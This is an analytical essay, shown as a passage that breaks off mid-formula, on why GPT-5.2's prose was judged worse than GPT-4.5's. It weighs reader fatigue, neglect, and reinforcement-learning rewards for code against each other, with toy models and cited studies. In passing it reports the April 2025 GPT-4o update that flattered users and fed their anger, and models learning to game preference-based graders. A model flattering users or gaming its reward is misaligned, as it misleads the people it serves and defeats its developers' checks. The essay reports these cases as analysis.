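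Parse gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and counted the answers that contained the word "I'd". Fogarty reports that the share rose dramatically from older models to newer ones. She finds it annoying when a chatbot refers to itself in the first person, and the count confirms that the increase she and others had noticed was real.

The result doesn't show that the writing got worse. "I'd start with the boiler" is a good sentence, and some readers find it warmer than "It is advisable to start with the boiler". Counting the share of answers that contain a word also favours short answers, because a longer answer has more chances to include it. The result is better evidence against the claim that only readers changed than it is evidence about which model wrote best.

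Results from other counts are mixed. The website NC-Bench tests models for bad writing habits in 18 scenarios and gives higher scores to those with fewer of them. On its *Sentence opener variety* test, GPT-5.2 scored 42.7%, below the average of 59.4% and the 84.8% of GPT-4o's August 2024 version. It did better on *AI-ism word frequency*, which counts stock AI vocabulary, scoring 61.7% while GPT-4o scored under 10%.

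So GPT-5.2 had mostly stopped using the words people make fun of, but it kept starting sentences in much the same way. Eighteen scenarios is a small sample, though these gaps are large. The repetition might explain why so many users called the prose robotic without being able to point to a word. The change in vocabulary also complicates the fatigue view, because a reader who was sick of "delve" and "tapestry" should have found GPT-5.2 a relief.

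Models seem to replace their verbal tics more often than they lose them. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, counted tics across several generations of models for the marketing company Graphite. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less than people did before ChatGPT, but it said what things aren't 12 times as often as human writers. Graphite's October update to *AI Tells* (2026) compared whole vocabularies and found that the GPT models' word choice was moving further from human writing, while the word choice of Anthropic's Claude models was moving closer. Most of these findings concern models newer than GPT-5.2, but they measure changes in the text itself, which tired readers can't have caused.

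A good count needs a fair comparison with human prose, since the natural rate of any feature depends on the subject and the genre. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) controls for both. The researchers cut human texts into chunks of about 500 words, gave the first chunk to six language models, and asked each to write 500 more words in the same style. They could then compare each model's continuation with what the author wrote next, with topic, genre and length all roughly equal. The six models predate GPT-4.5, but the same method could be used on saved continuations by GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 to show which strayed further from human habits.

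Even that would miss a lot. Much human writing is bad, so distance from it is a poor measure of quality. A dash that clarifies a sentence also counts the same as one that clutters it.

### Readability formulas

Hylak's complaint at the town hall was that people found the new prose hard to read, and there are old formulas for estimating that. The best known, Flesch reading ease, uses only the length of sentences and words:

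$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A higher score means easier text. A tenant might write to the landlord, "The boiler failed on Monday. The flat is cold. Please send someone." That message has 12 words, 3 sentences and 15 syllables, and scores 97. As a single sentence, it could read, "The flat is cold because the boiler failed on Monday, so please send someone." This version has 14 words and 18 syllables and scores only 84, although it is no harder to follow and states why the flat is cold, which the first version leaves the reader to infer.

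The formula therefore rewards what Miller and Shumer disliked about GPT-5.2. Breaking an argument into 58 short bullets and leaving out every "because" would probably raise the score, and shuffling the words within each sentence wouldn't change it. The formula measures the length of words and sentences, but it misses much of what users found hard to follow in GPT-5.2. Even if GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on reading ease, that wouldn't show it was easier to read.

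### A test that would separate the two views

Archived answers could settle much of this. OpenAI has removed both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT, so researchers would need answers from both models to the same requests, saved while the models were available. They should avoid collections of people's favourites, since users tend to keep answers they liked. Outputs from old benchmark runs would be safer. Each GPT-5.2 answer would also need to be labelled as Instant or Thinking, with its reasoning setting.

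Two groups of readers, people who hardly ever use chatbots and people who use them every day, would then rate the answers without knowing the source. Each reader would pick the better answer in every pair and mark each answer out of ten. The marks are necessary because a reader tired of chatbot prose might dislike both answers, which a preference alone wouldn't show.

If the prose got worse, light and heavy users should prefer GPT-4.5 by similar margins. If only the readers changed, light users should have no preference or prefer GPT-5.2, and heavy users should rate both models lower than light users do. Both may well have happened. Light users might prefer GPT-4.5 slightly and heavy users strongly, which would mean that GPT-5.2 wrote somewhat worse and readers also tired of its habits.

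The study would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% preference for GPT-4.5 from an even split. To detect a five-point difference between light and heavy users, it would need about 1,570 comparisons from each group. Several ratings from one reader are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher. Surge AI has still already run more comparisons than that for Hemingway-bench.

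If only the heavy users preferred GPT-4.5, the result would still be ambiguous. roon could say that they were tired of GPT-5.2's mannerisms, and a critic could answer that they had learned to see faults that beginners overlook. The researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people who rarely use chatbots to read forty answers from either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.2 over a week, and having them rate the first few and the last few. If the ratings fell equally in both groups, people tire of chatbot prose whichever model wrote it. If they fell much faster for GPT-5.2, readers tire of its prose sooner because of a real difference in the writing.

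## The view that OpenAI neglected writing and can catch up

Altman in effect argued at the town hall that GPT-5.2's prose suffered because OpenAI put its limited effort elsewhere, and that more effort should fix it because one model can be good at both code and prose.

The argument doesn't explain why neglect would make prose worse rather than leave it roughly unchanged. One possibility is that a new model doesn't automatically have all its predecessor's skills. GPT-5.2 was not a fine-tune of an earlier model, so some of the skill could have been lost if nobody repeated the kind of post-training work that OpenAI credited for GPT-4.5's nuance. Another possibility is that some other part of the training damaged the prose and nobody was checking, in which case neglect would explain only why OpenAI failed to prevent the damage.

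### What OpenAI has to ration

Every one to two months, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 research projects to guide how they share out computing power. Chen described the process in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview published ten days before GPT-5.2 came out. About 500 people work in research, fewer than two per project on average. Chen said the hardest decisions concern projects "we just can't fund right now", and that staff try to make backroom deals for chips.

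Altman's "limited bandwidth" could have meant both staff time and computing power, since a project ranked low in Chen's system gets fewer chips and everyone knows it isn't a priority. Chen said that exploratory research uses more computing power than training the finished models, and that OpenAI had spent the previous six months building up its pre-training. A team with an idea for better prose would have had to compete with that work for scarce training runs to test it. OpenAI hasn't published the ranking, so outsiders can't check where writing stood.

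OpenAI also spent money on professionals who could supply examples of office work, and it could presumably have used that money to hire more editors and novelists.

Writing could also be neglected without anyone deciding to neglect it. In October 2025, Altman told Tyler Cowen that he very rarely assigns people work, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). If most of them prefer problems in mathematics and code, those areas will get more attention than their rank alone would give them. Chen helps coach the American team for an international programming contest, and he likes to try new models on a puzzle about random-number generators. One executive's interests don't prove much about a staff of 500, but they suggest that he would notice faults in mathematics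 and code before faults in writing.

### How a flaw can pass the release tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company started withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

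OpenAI ran each new version on stored sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced staff then spent time talking to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch. Finally, a small number of users tried the model, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

The GPT-4o update did well on the stored questions, and the trial users liked it. Some staff testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Managers released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

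Poor prose could get through in the same way. A tester who finds the explanations choppy has only an impression to set against the scores that favor a launch. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly. Personality covers some of what users later disliked about GPT-5.2, but the list doesn't mention clear writing. OpenAI also expected to keep learning about subtle changes in tone or style partly from use after release.

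OpenAI may have had private writing tests for GPT-5.2. If so, they either missed the problem or didn't stop the launch.

The GPT-4o case also shows the limits of neglect as an explanation. OpenAI thought the flattery came from a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had no test to catch the flaw before release, but the training had already produced it.

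### The code red and the business customers

Altman declared his "code red" in a memo to staff on 1 December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported that he called it "a critical time for ChatGPT". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on the chatbot and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents.

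The reports don't support the view that OpenAI gave up prose for code at this point. Android Authority (2025) lists the goals as personalisation, speed, reliability and getting ChatGPT to answer more questions, and doesn't include coding. Bloomberg reported that Altman did not say exactly which fixes should come first. If a push to improve ChatGPT for ordinary users affected its prose at all, it should have helped.

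Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, discussed the memo with reporters on the day GPT-5.2 came out. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quotes her as saying that a code red helps the company "define things that can be deprioritized". She didn't say writing was one of them, but her remark shows that OpenAI deliberately gives some work lower priority, as Altman said it had done with GPT-5.2's prose.

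The code red also can't explain the model's whole design, because OpenAI must have settled most of its priorities before then. Simo said OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months", and the company told reporters that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. Shumer had started using it six days before the memo. The emergency may still have affected the launch date or some late adjustments.

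Competition for business customers better explains those priorities. Kahn reports that OpenAI had an early lead in coding but that, by some figures, Anthropic had overtaken it among large companies. OpenAI's early testers included the legal software company Harvey, the note-taking app Notion, Box, Shopify and Zoom. The feedback OpenAI cited from all five in its launch post was about long reasoning tasks and the use of software tools, even though lawyers and note-takers write a lot of prose.

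A stronger model can also bring in money quickly. Altman told reporters that OpenAI's API revenue roughly doubled in the first 48 hours after GPT-5's release in August, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. OpenAI then charged developers 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, saying the new model was more capable. Developers could check within a day whether it coded better on their own software, but it is much harder to show them that its explanations read better.

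### The story about grief

If neglect is the problem, OpenAI's models should write better when the company tries. It seems to have tried in early 2025. That March, Altman announced on X that OpenAI had trained a model "good at creative writing", though he didn't yet know how or when the company would release it. He said it was the first time AI writing had really struck him.

Mowshowitz reprinted the post and its accompanying story in *They Took MY Job?*. Altman had asked for a short story about AI and grief that was metafictional, meaning that it draws attention to being made up. The narrator begins by admitting that the story comes with instructions. Readers disagreed about whether it was any good, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. Two narrative scholars, Jim Phelan and Stefan Iversen, read it aloud and discussed it in a recording for Project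 Narrative (2025).

The story is some evidence that OpenAI could produce more ambitious prose when it made that a goal. But it is only one story, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, chose it. Nobody outside the company knows how many others he rejected. A story about AI and grief also suits a machine narrator unusually well. His post didn't describe the model's coding ability, so it can't show that one model could both write and code well.

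Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know what became of the model. When GPT-5 appeared in August, Purohit wrote in *Can AI Write Creatively?* that it was unclear whether the mystery model was GPT-5 or something OpenAI never released. If OpenAI shelved it, the company had a way to improve its models' prose and didn't use it, which fits Altman's account well. If the work went into GPT-5, then OpenAI did make an effort, and we can judge the result by GPT-5's writing.

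### GPT-5, the "writing collaborator"

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "our most capable writing collaborator yet". The company named writing, coding and health as three of ChatGPT's most common uses and said GPT-5 was better at all of them. It promised "literary depth and rhythm", including free verse and unrhymed iambic pentameter, along with better help on reports, emails and memos. It gave test scores for coding and health, but for writing it only printed samples from GPT-5 next to ones from GPT-4o. It did not compare GPT-5's prose with GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 replaced both older models in ChatGPT that day.

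Early outside opinions of GPT-5's writing were fairly good. Platformer's reporter thought it clearly better than OpenAI's past models at creative writing. AI Sidequest's *GPT-5 versus GPT-4o* tested three kinds of writing. Its writer gave both models about 30 of her own articles and asked them to finish a new one in her voice. GPT-4o "completely failed". GPT-5 came much closer, though she thought it got 80% of the way to her style in some runs and only 40% in others. She couldn't say which model wrote the better letter to a city councillor about potholes. In ordinary answers, she noticed GPT-5's flatter tone more than any difference in quality.

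So GPT-5 probably did improve on GPT-4o at some writing tasks. But for creative writing, Arena's voters ranked it slightly below GPT-5.2 and far below GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had advertised GPT-5's writing and later admitted to neglecting GPT-5.2's. Either the August claims about GPT-5 were mostly marketing, or OpenAI made a real effort and still fell well short of GPT-4.5. In the second case, lack of effort can't be the whole explanation.

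GPT-5.1 fits Altman's account better. It came out in November 2025, three months after GPT-5, and ranks far above GPT-5 at the same high reasoning setting. OpenAI was then working on how its models sounded. It had given GPT-5.1 Instant a warmer tone, and an OpenAI Podcast episode on GPT-5.1 featured a post-training research lead and a product manager who worked on the model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 followed a month later with an emphasis on professional work, and the rank dropped again.

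This is what we'd expect if the quality of the prose depended on how much attention OpenAI paid to it. The changes were also quick, so the prose wasn't stuck at a low level. But three models are a very small sample, and work on a model's personality isn't quite the same as work on its writing.

### Whether intelligence carries over to prose

Altman was also optimistic because he considers intelligence "fungible". In its strong form, this means that any gain in reasoning spreads to other skills. GPT-5.2 is evidence against the strong form, since it reasoned better than GPT-4.5 but wrote worse.

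In OpenAI's detailed launch results, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1 on all 39 scores. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, because OpenAI ran most of the GPT-5.2 tests at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.1 offered. Since scores rose together on many different tests, the results might seem to support the idea that they all depend on one general ability.

A simple model of test scores shows why this says little about writing. Suppose that model $i$ gets the following score on test $j$:

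$$s_{ij} = b_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $b_j$ is how much the test depends on that ability, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to that model on that test. If we scale $g$ and each test's scores to a variance of 1, and the $e_{ij}$ terms are uncorrelated with $g$ and with each other, the correlation between tests $j$ and $k$ is $b_j b_k$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $b$ is 0.9 for both a coding test and a mathematics test but only 0.3 for prose quality. Coding and mathematics scores would correlate at 0.81, which looks like strong evidence for a single general ability. Prose scores would correlate with each of them at only 0.27, and general ability would account for just 9% of the variation between models in how well they write. The correlation between coding and mathematics would be 0.81 whatever the value of $b$ for prose, so to estimate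 that value we'd need prose scores for many models, and OpenAI's list has none.

Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that one skill carries over to another. A company that works on code, mathematics and spreadsheets at the same time will see all three scores rise together, whether or not progress on one helps with the others.

Style also probably depends less on general ability than most tested skills do. A model needs some intelligence to work out what a letter about a broken boiler should include. But it could present those facts in two friendly paragraphs or nine bullet points, and being better at mathematics won't help it judge which the landlord would rather read. GPT-4.5 was far behind GPT-5.2 on the coding tests but ranks well above it for creative writing.

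A weaker version of Altman's claim, that a single model can be good at both writing and coding, is much easier to believe. Claude Opus 4.5 was already on sale when GPT-5.2 came out. Programmers liked Claude models, and Opus 4.5 had a modest lead over GPT-5.2 on Every's writing requests. This suggests that a model could be good enough at code to worry OpenAI and still write at least as well as GPT-5.2.

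### Whether code will always come first

OpenAI's reasons for favouring code may last longer than "limited bandwidth" suggests. Businesses will go on paying for code, and OpenAI also wants to automate research. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an automated researcher as the company's bigger bet, and such a system would need to be very good at writing and running code. Altman told Cowen that the way to make money from the world's smartest model was to discover new science with it. Any gain in coding may therefore help OpenAI build its next model, while better prose has no equally obvious benefit. If writing always ranks below coding, OpenAI may never fix it, even if it could.

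However, hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and most of what they get from it is prose. OpenAI listed writing among the most common uses. The code red showed that the company will delay advertising, a new source of income, when it thinks people might leave for a rival chatbot. Altman also told Cowen that he was happy for OpenAI to do some things that don't make the most money.

Having so many readers gives OpenAI a strong reason to avoid prose that drives people away, but a weaker reason to make its prose excellent. Someone who finds an answer dull may still get what they needed and come back the next day, so dull writing may not show up in the usage figures. Ratings can even favor worse answers, as they did in April 2025, when trial users liked the version of GPT-4o that flattered them.

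## The view that rewards for code and mathematics flatten prose

Altman said OpenAI had neglected GPT-5.2's prose, but Jared Friedman blames the way OpenAI and its rivals trained their models for code and mathematics. In the Winter 2027 edition of Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, he writes that models have got worse at writing as they have got better at both, and he calls this "a structural issue". He says the rewards that make a model good at code "actively flatten voice and style".

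If Friedman is right, he explains why a neglected skill would get worse instead of staying the same, which Altman's account does not. The problem would also be harder to fix, because even if OpenAI hired more editors, further training on code would keep undoing their work.

But Friedman cites no study in his short pitch to founders. He also says that the major labs will always favour coding over style when they have to choose, which could be true even if rewards for code did not harm prose.

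### How a reward for correct code could affect prose

The program that grades the median function doesn't check the model's explanation of its code. If the function passes, reinforcement learning makes the whole answer more likely, including the explanation. If answers written in sentence fragments pass slightly more often, the model will write more fragments.

Training can also reduce variety. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when one answer becomes more likely, others must become less likely. A model that could explain a median in twenty good ways may end up using the same one nearly every time. Programmers don't mind this kind of repetition if the code is reliable, but readers soon notice when answers keep opening with the same sentence.

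A reasoning model's working notes could also make its prose worse. If the grader checks only the final answer, the notes can become compressed, with missing words and sudden corrections, as long as they help the model get the answer right. The same parameters produce the notes and the final text, so some of these habits could carry over into the final text. Aladdin Kumar's complaint about mid-sentence corrections closely resembles this pattern, but it is one user's report, and outsiders can't compare the phrasing with the raw notes because OpenAI hides them.

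A model may also lose skills it doesn't practice in training. It uses the same parameters to write code and letters, so a change that improves its code can make its letters worse. If the training includes no letters, nothing corrects this. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers coding questions tersely half the time and fluently the other half. In this invented example, terse answers pass the tests 90% of the time and fluent ones 80%, perhaps because a longer answer gives the model more chances to contradict itself. A pass earns one point and a failure earns nothing, so terse answers earn 0.9 points on average and fluent ones 0.8.

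At each step, training multiplies the probability of each style by $e$ raised to the power of its average score, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, the ratio of terse answers to fluent ones. The odds start at 1, so after $t$ steps they are

$$e^{(0.9-0.8)t} = e^{0.1t}$$

After 10 steps, 73% of answers are terse (odds of 2.7 to 1). After 50 steps, 99.3% are terse (148 to 1). Over those 50 steps, the pass rate rises from 85% to 89.9%. A developer who watches only the pass rate will see it improve steadily and won't notice that fluent answers have almost disappeared.

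A bonus of 0.1 points for fluent answers stops the drift, because both styles then earn 0.9. If the developer adds the bonus only after step 50, the model stays at 99.3% terse. A bonus of 0.2 would reverse the drift at the same speed, returning the model to an even split after another 50 steps.

Developers often use a penalty for leaving the starting model. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

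$$D = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the starting model and $p(y)$ is its probability now. Training then maximises the average score minus $\beta D$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the drift stops when the odds reach $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the model ends up 52.5% terse, with $\beta = 0.1$ it ends up 73% terse, and with $\beta = 0.02$ it still reaches 99.3%. The penalty limits the drift but doesn't remove it. It also holds back useful changes, so a developer who wants large gains in coding has a reason to keep it weak.

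The most important assumption is that terse answers pass more often. If fluent answers passed more often, perhaps because explaining a step helps the model get it right, the same training would make the model more fluent. OpenAI hasn't said which style did better in GPT-5.2's training, if either did.

The example also holds the two pass rates constant. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model on the forum LessWrong, is more realistic because each way of answering improves faster the more the model uses it. If fluent answers caught up after 10 steps, the drift would stop at 73% terse answers. But fluent answers get less practice as they become rarer, so catching up becomes harder. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar pattern as "rich-get-richer dynamics". The starting point also matters, because a model that began with only 1% terse answers would need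 46 steps to reach half.

The speed of the drift is also arbitrary. Many experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 85% of the answers pass, the standard deviation is about 0.36. Dividing by it turns a gap of 0.1 into 0.28, which makes the drift nearly three times as fast for steps of the same size.

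Finally, the example covers only coding answers, but users complained about explanations and ordinary conversation, so the terseness would have to carry over to those. If a tenth of each push towards terseness also affected letters, 50 steps would leave the letters 62% terse. *Physics of RL* includes this kind of transfer and predicts more of it between similar tasks. A coding answer is fairly close to a technical explanation but has little in common with a letter to a landlord.

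### Traits that spread with correct answers

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how training can spread a trait that the reward ignores. They showed that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. For a trait that one can read off the text, such as terseness, the equation is

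$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is the amount of the trait in an answer, $T$ is its average over all answers, and $\omega$ is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The trait becomes more common if training, on average, makes the answers that have it more likely. In the worked example, the share of terse answers rises from 50% to 52.5% in the first step, and the covariance equals this increase of 2.5 percentage points.

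Soubki and colleagues first tried this on a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward, and varied how closely the trait correlated with the answers' quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became rarer when it was negative, although the reward was the same in every run. If no answer had the trait at the start, it couldn't spread.

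They then trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The share of correct hints varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. They measured how much a wrong hint shifted the model's answers towards it, and the equation's running total closely matched the changes they measured.

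The match is less impressive than it sounds because, for a trait like this, the equation holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. The experiment usefully shows that researchers can estimate the covariance well from samples. It doesn't show that flat prose goes with correct code, which somebody would have to measure.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, built it to study misaligned behaviour, but co-author Gabriel Wu works at OpenAI. With saved copies of a model from different points in its training, OpenAI could use methods like this to study traits such as sentence length and the use of bullet points.

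### Loss of variety

Experiments support the loss of variety much more directly, at least for answers to mathematics and coding problems. Researchers measure variety by entropy. If a model gives the possible next tokens probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If a model assigns equal probability to four ways of starting a sentence, the entropy at that point is 1.39 nats. If training raises one of them to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17 nats, and the model will start nearly every such sentence the same way.

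Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, using verifiable rewards and no penalty for diverging from the starting model. Entropy fell sharply in every run and ended near zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, those shares had reached 94% and over 93%.

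The two were so closely linked that a single formula fitted all the runs:

$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

$R$ is the score on test problems, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. As entropy falls, the models' output becomes less varied and the score rises, until entropy reaches zero and the score levels off at $b - a$.

Cui and colleagues traced the loss of entropy to training that, in their runs, mostly strengthened choices the models already favoured. Rewarding a common choice makes it more dominant and lowers entropy, whereas rewarding a rare one raises it.

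They measured entropy on the problems the models were training on, so it could fall much less in a letter or a story. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy also fell on prompts from other subjects, but more slowly than on prompts from the training subject.

GPT-5.2 scored low for varied sentence openings on NC-Bench, as one would expect if some of this loss had carried over to its prose. But the score could have other causes, such as training on many examples in the same house style.

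The loss of variety also isn't inevitable. Cui and colleagues tested two remedies, which limited training updates on the few tokens that reduced entropy most. Both kept entropy higher and improved the models' results in mathematics. Even developers who care only about mathematics therefore have a reason to preserve variety, because a model that always tries the same approach stops learning. Cui and colleagues didn't test whether the remedies also make explanations less repetitive.

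### Whether other skills fade

The experiments on forgetting mostly go against Friedman. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on nothing but mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and got a reward for each correct final answer. Two others learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model, which wrote them either with or without its thinking mode. The researchers then tested all the copies on other tasks:

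| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Examples, thinking mode | Examples, no thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
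| HaluEval (made-up information) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. Training on examples raised the mathematics scores but lowered all the others, some to almost zero. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models and found the same broad pattern across model families and sizes.

The experiment started from a base model, which had not learned an assistant's style, so it could not show whether the training would damage that style. The base model's score of 10 on CoQA is also suspiciously low. It may have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the required format, in which case part of the later gain came from learning the format.

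Huan and colleagues also looked at which words the training had changed. When the model trained by reinforcement learning solved mathematics problems, the words that stood out were logical ones such as "But" and "So", which it chose where the base model would have preferred other words. In these solutions, the training seems to have encouraged the kind of connecting word that GPT-5.2's bulleted lists leave out.

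In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) got a similar result with a smaller Qwen model that had already learned to act as an assistant. They trained dozens of copies on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then gave them six other tests covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, following instructions and coding. Scores on these tests hardly changed when the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

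The researchers attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself, so training mostly changes the probabilities of answers it might already have given. Supervised fine-tuning pulls it towards text from another source, which may be very different. To predict how much the model would forget, they measured the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, with the two models' places in the formula swapped. This measure accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment with a small image classifier. For the toy experiment, they also built a set of examples that kept the classifier as close as possible to its starting point. Training on those examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the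 distance seems to matter more than the method.

This finding offers only limited reassurance about prose. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that when several solutions work equally well, reinforcement learning tends to find the one nearest the starting model. In the worked example, however, terse answers score higher, so the model drifts towards them. By the researchers' measure, its distance from the starting model grows from 0.12 after 10 steps to 1.8 after 50. If the two styles had the same pass rate, the model wouldn't move at all. A long run on code could therefore leave most skills intact and still change a style that lowers scores by even a few points.

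Two other experiments found little harm. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that training Qwen models with 3 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics barely changed their scores on three general tests. *VerIF* (2025), which rewarded models for following instructions, found no general decline and some improvement on MT-Bench. MT-Bench is closer to ordinary chat than most of these tests because a model judges whole answers. But following instructions is a different task from writing code, so this result is weaker evidence about Friedman's claim.

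Some experiments did find damage. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that a Qwen model that handles both images and text lost 7% on perception after training on rewards for reasoning alone. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) found that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models improved on skills they had been weak at but got clearly worse at some they had mastered, while Qwen models avoided the large drops.

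That difference matters because the training experiments in Huan et al., Shenfeld et al. and *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* all used Qwen models. Their reassuring results may be partly specific to Qwen, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5.2 behaves more like Qwen or Llama.

A model can regain skills that fade during training. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained a model on one problem at a time. When training returned to an earlier problem, the model got better at it again, but its average over the full test fell from 80.16 to 78.47. The paper describes the worst cases as partial or temporary forgetting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training with verifiable rewards changed which answers a model gave more than how it represented arithmetic mistakes internally. If style works the same way, a model that writes flat prose by default may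 still be able to write better. Shumer got flowing paragraphs from GPT-5.2 when he asked for them, which fits this explanation.

### From small open models to GPT-5.2

None of these experiments had people read a model's prose from before and after it trained on code. Most of the forgetting tests have a right answer or a rule that a program can check, so a model could keep its score on them even if its explanations became choppy. The models were also small, with 32 billion parameters at most. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5.2's size or how long it trained the model on code.

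Researchers could test this directly by training an assistant model only on rewards for code and mathematics, saving a copy every few hundred steps, and asking each copy for the same letters and explanations. Readers would then compare the writing without knowing which copy came first. A second run with a small added reward for good prose would show how easily developers can prevent any damage. *RLMR* (2025) includes a similar experiment on creative writing, in which a comparison model learned only from pass-or-fail checks. It measures writing quality as well as how well models follow instructions.

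Supervised fine-tuning on examples may also have hurt the prose. If it causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, as the Qwen experiments suggest, the examples of office work in GPT-5.2's training data could have harmed the prose more than any reward for correct code, depending on when in training OpenAI used them. Friedman would then be right that training for professional work hurt the writing but wrong to blame the reward signals.

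The side-effect explanation could account for fragments, missing connections and repeated sentence patterns, because a program that checks code doesn't test for them. But it hardly explains why GPT-5.2 told people "you're not broken". That habit more likely came from training on how to talk to users, perhaps from efforts to make the model respond carefully to people in distress.

The simplest version of Friedman's claim, that more training on code always makes prose flatter, fits poorly with the order of OpenAI's releases. It implies that GPT-5.1 should rank below GPT-5, unless OpenAI had cut back on that training, which seems unlikely. Arena's voters instead rank GPT-5.1 well above both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 for creative writing. Claude Opus 4.5, which was good at both code and prose, is also evidence against Friedman's claim.

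Both cases make sense if rewards for code make prose worse and developers can counteract the effect. OpenAI's work on tone for GPT-5.1 may have acted like the bonus for fluent answers in the worked example, and a weaker bonus for GPT-5.2 would have let the prose get worse again. Altman and Friedman would then both be partly right, since training on code would cause the decline and neglect would explain why OpenAI didn't stop it. This is speculation, but it explains more than either account does alone. If it is right, OpenAI could fix the problem without giving up its gains in coding, provided it had a grader that could distinguish good prose from bad.

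## The view that writing lacks a reliable grader

To reward good prose in training, OpenAI needs a grader that can recognise it. The third explanation is that OpenAI has no such grader. No program can check whether a letter reads well, and the graders that developers use instead often score the worse draft higher. A company could therefore make its model's writing worse while working hard to improve it.

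Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked in an August 2024 post how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. He wrote that a grader trained on human choices measures only what looks good to people, and that a model that trains against it for too long learns to game it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the post on his blog.

### How a grader learns from choices

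When a rater prefers draft A of the letter about the boiler to draft B, the developer trains the grader with the penalty

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

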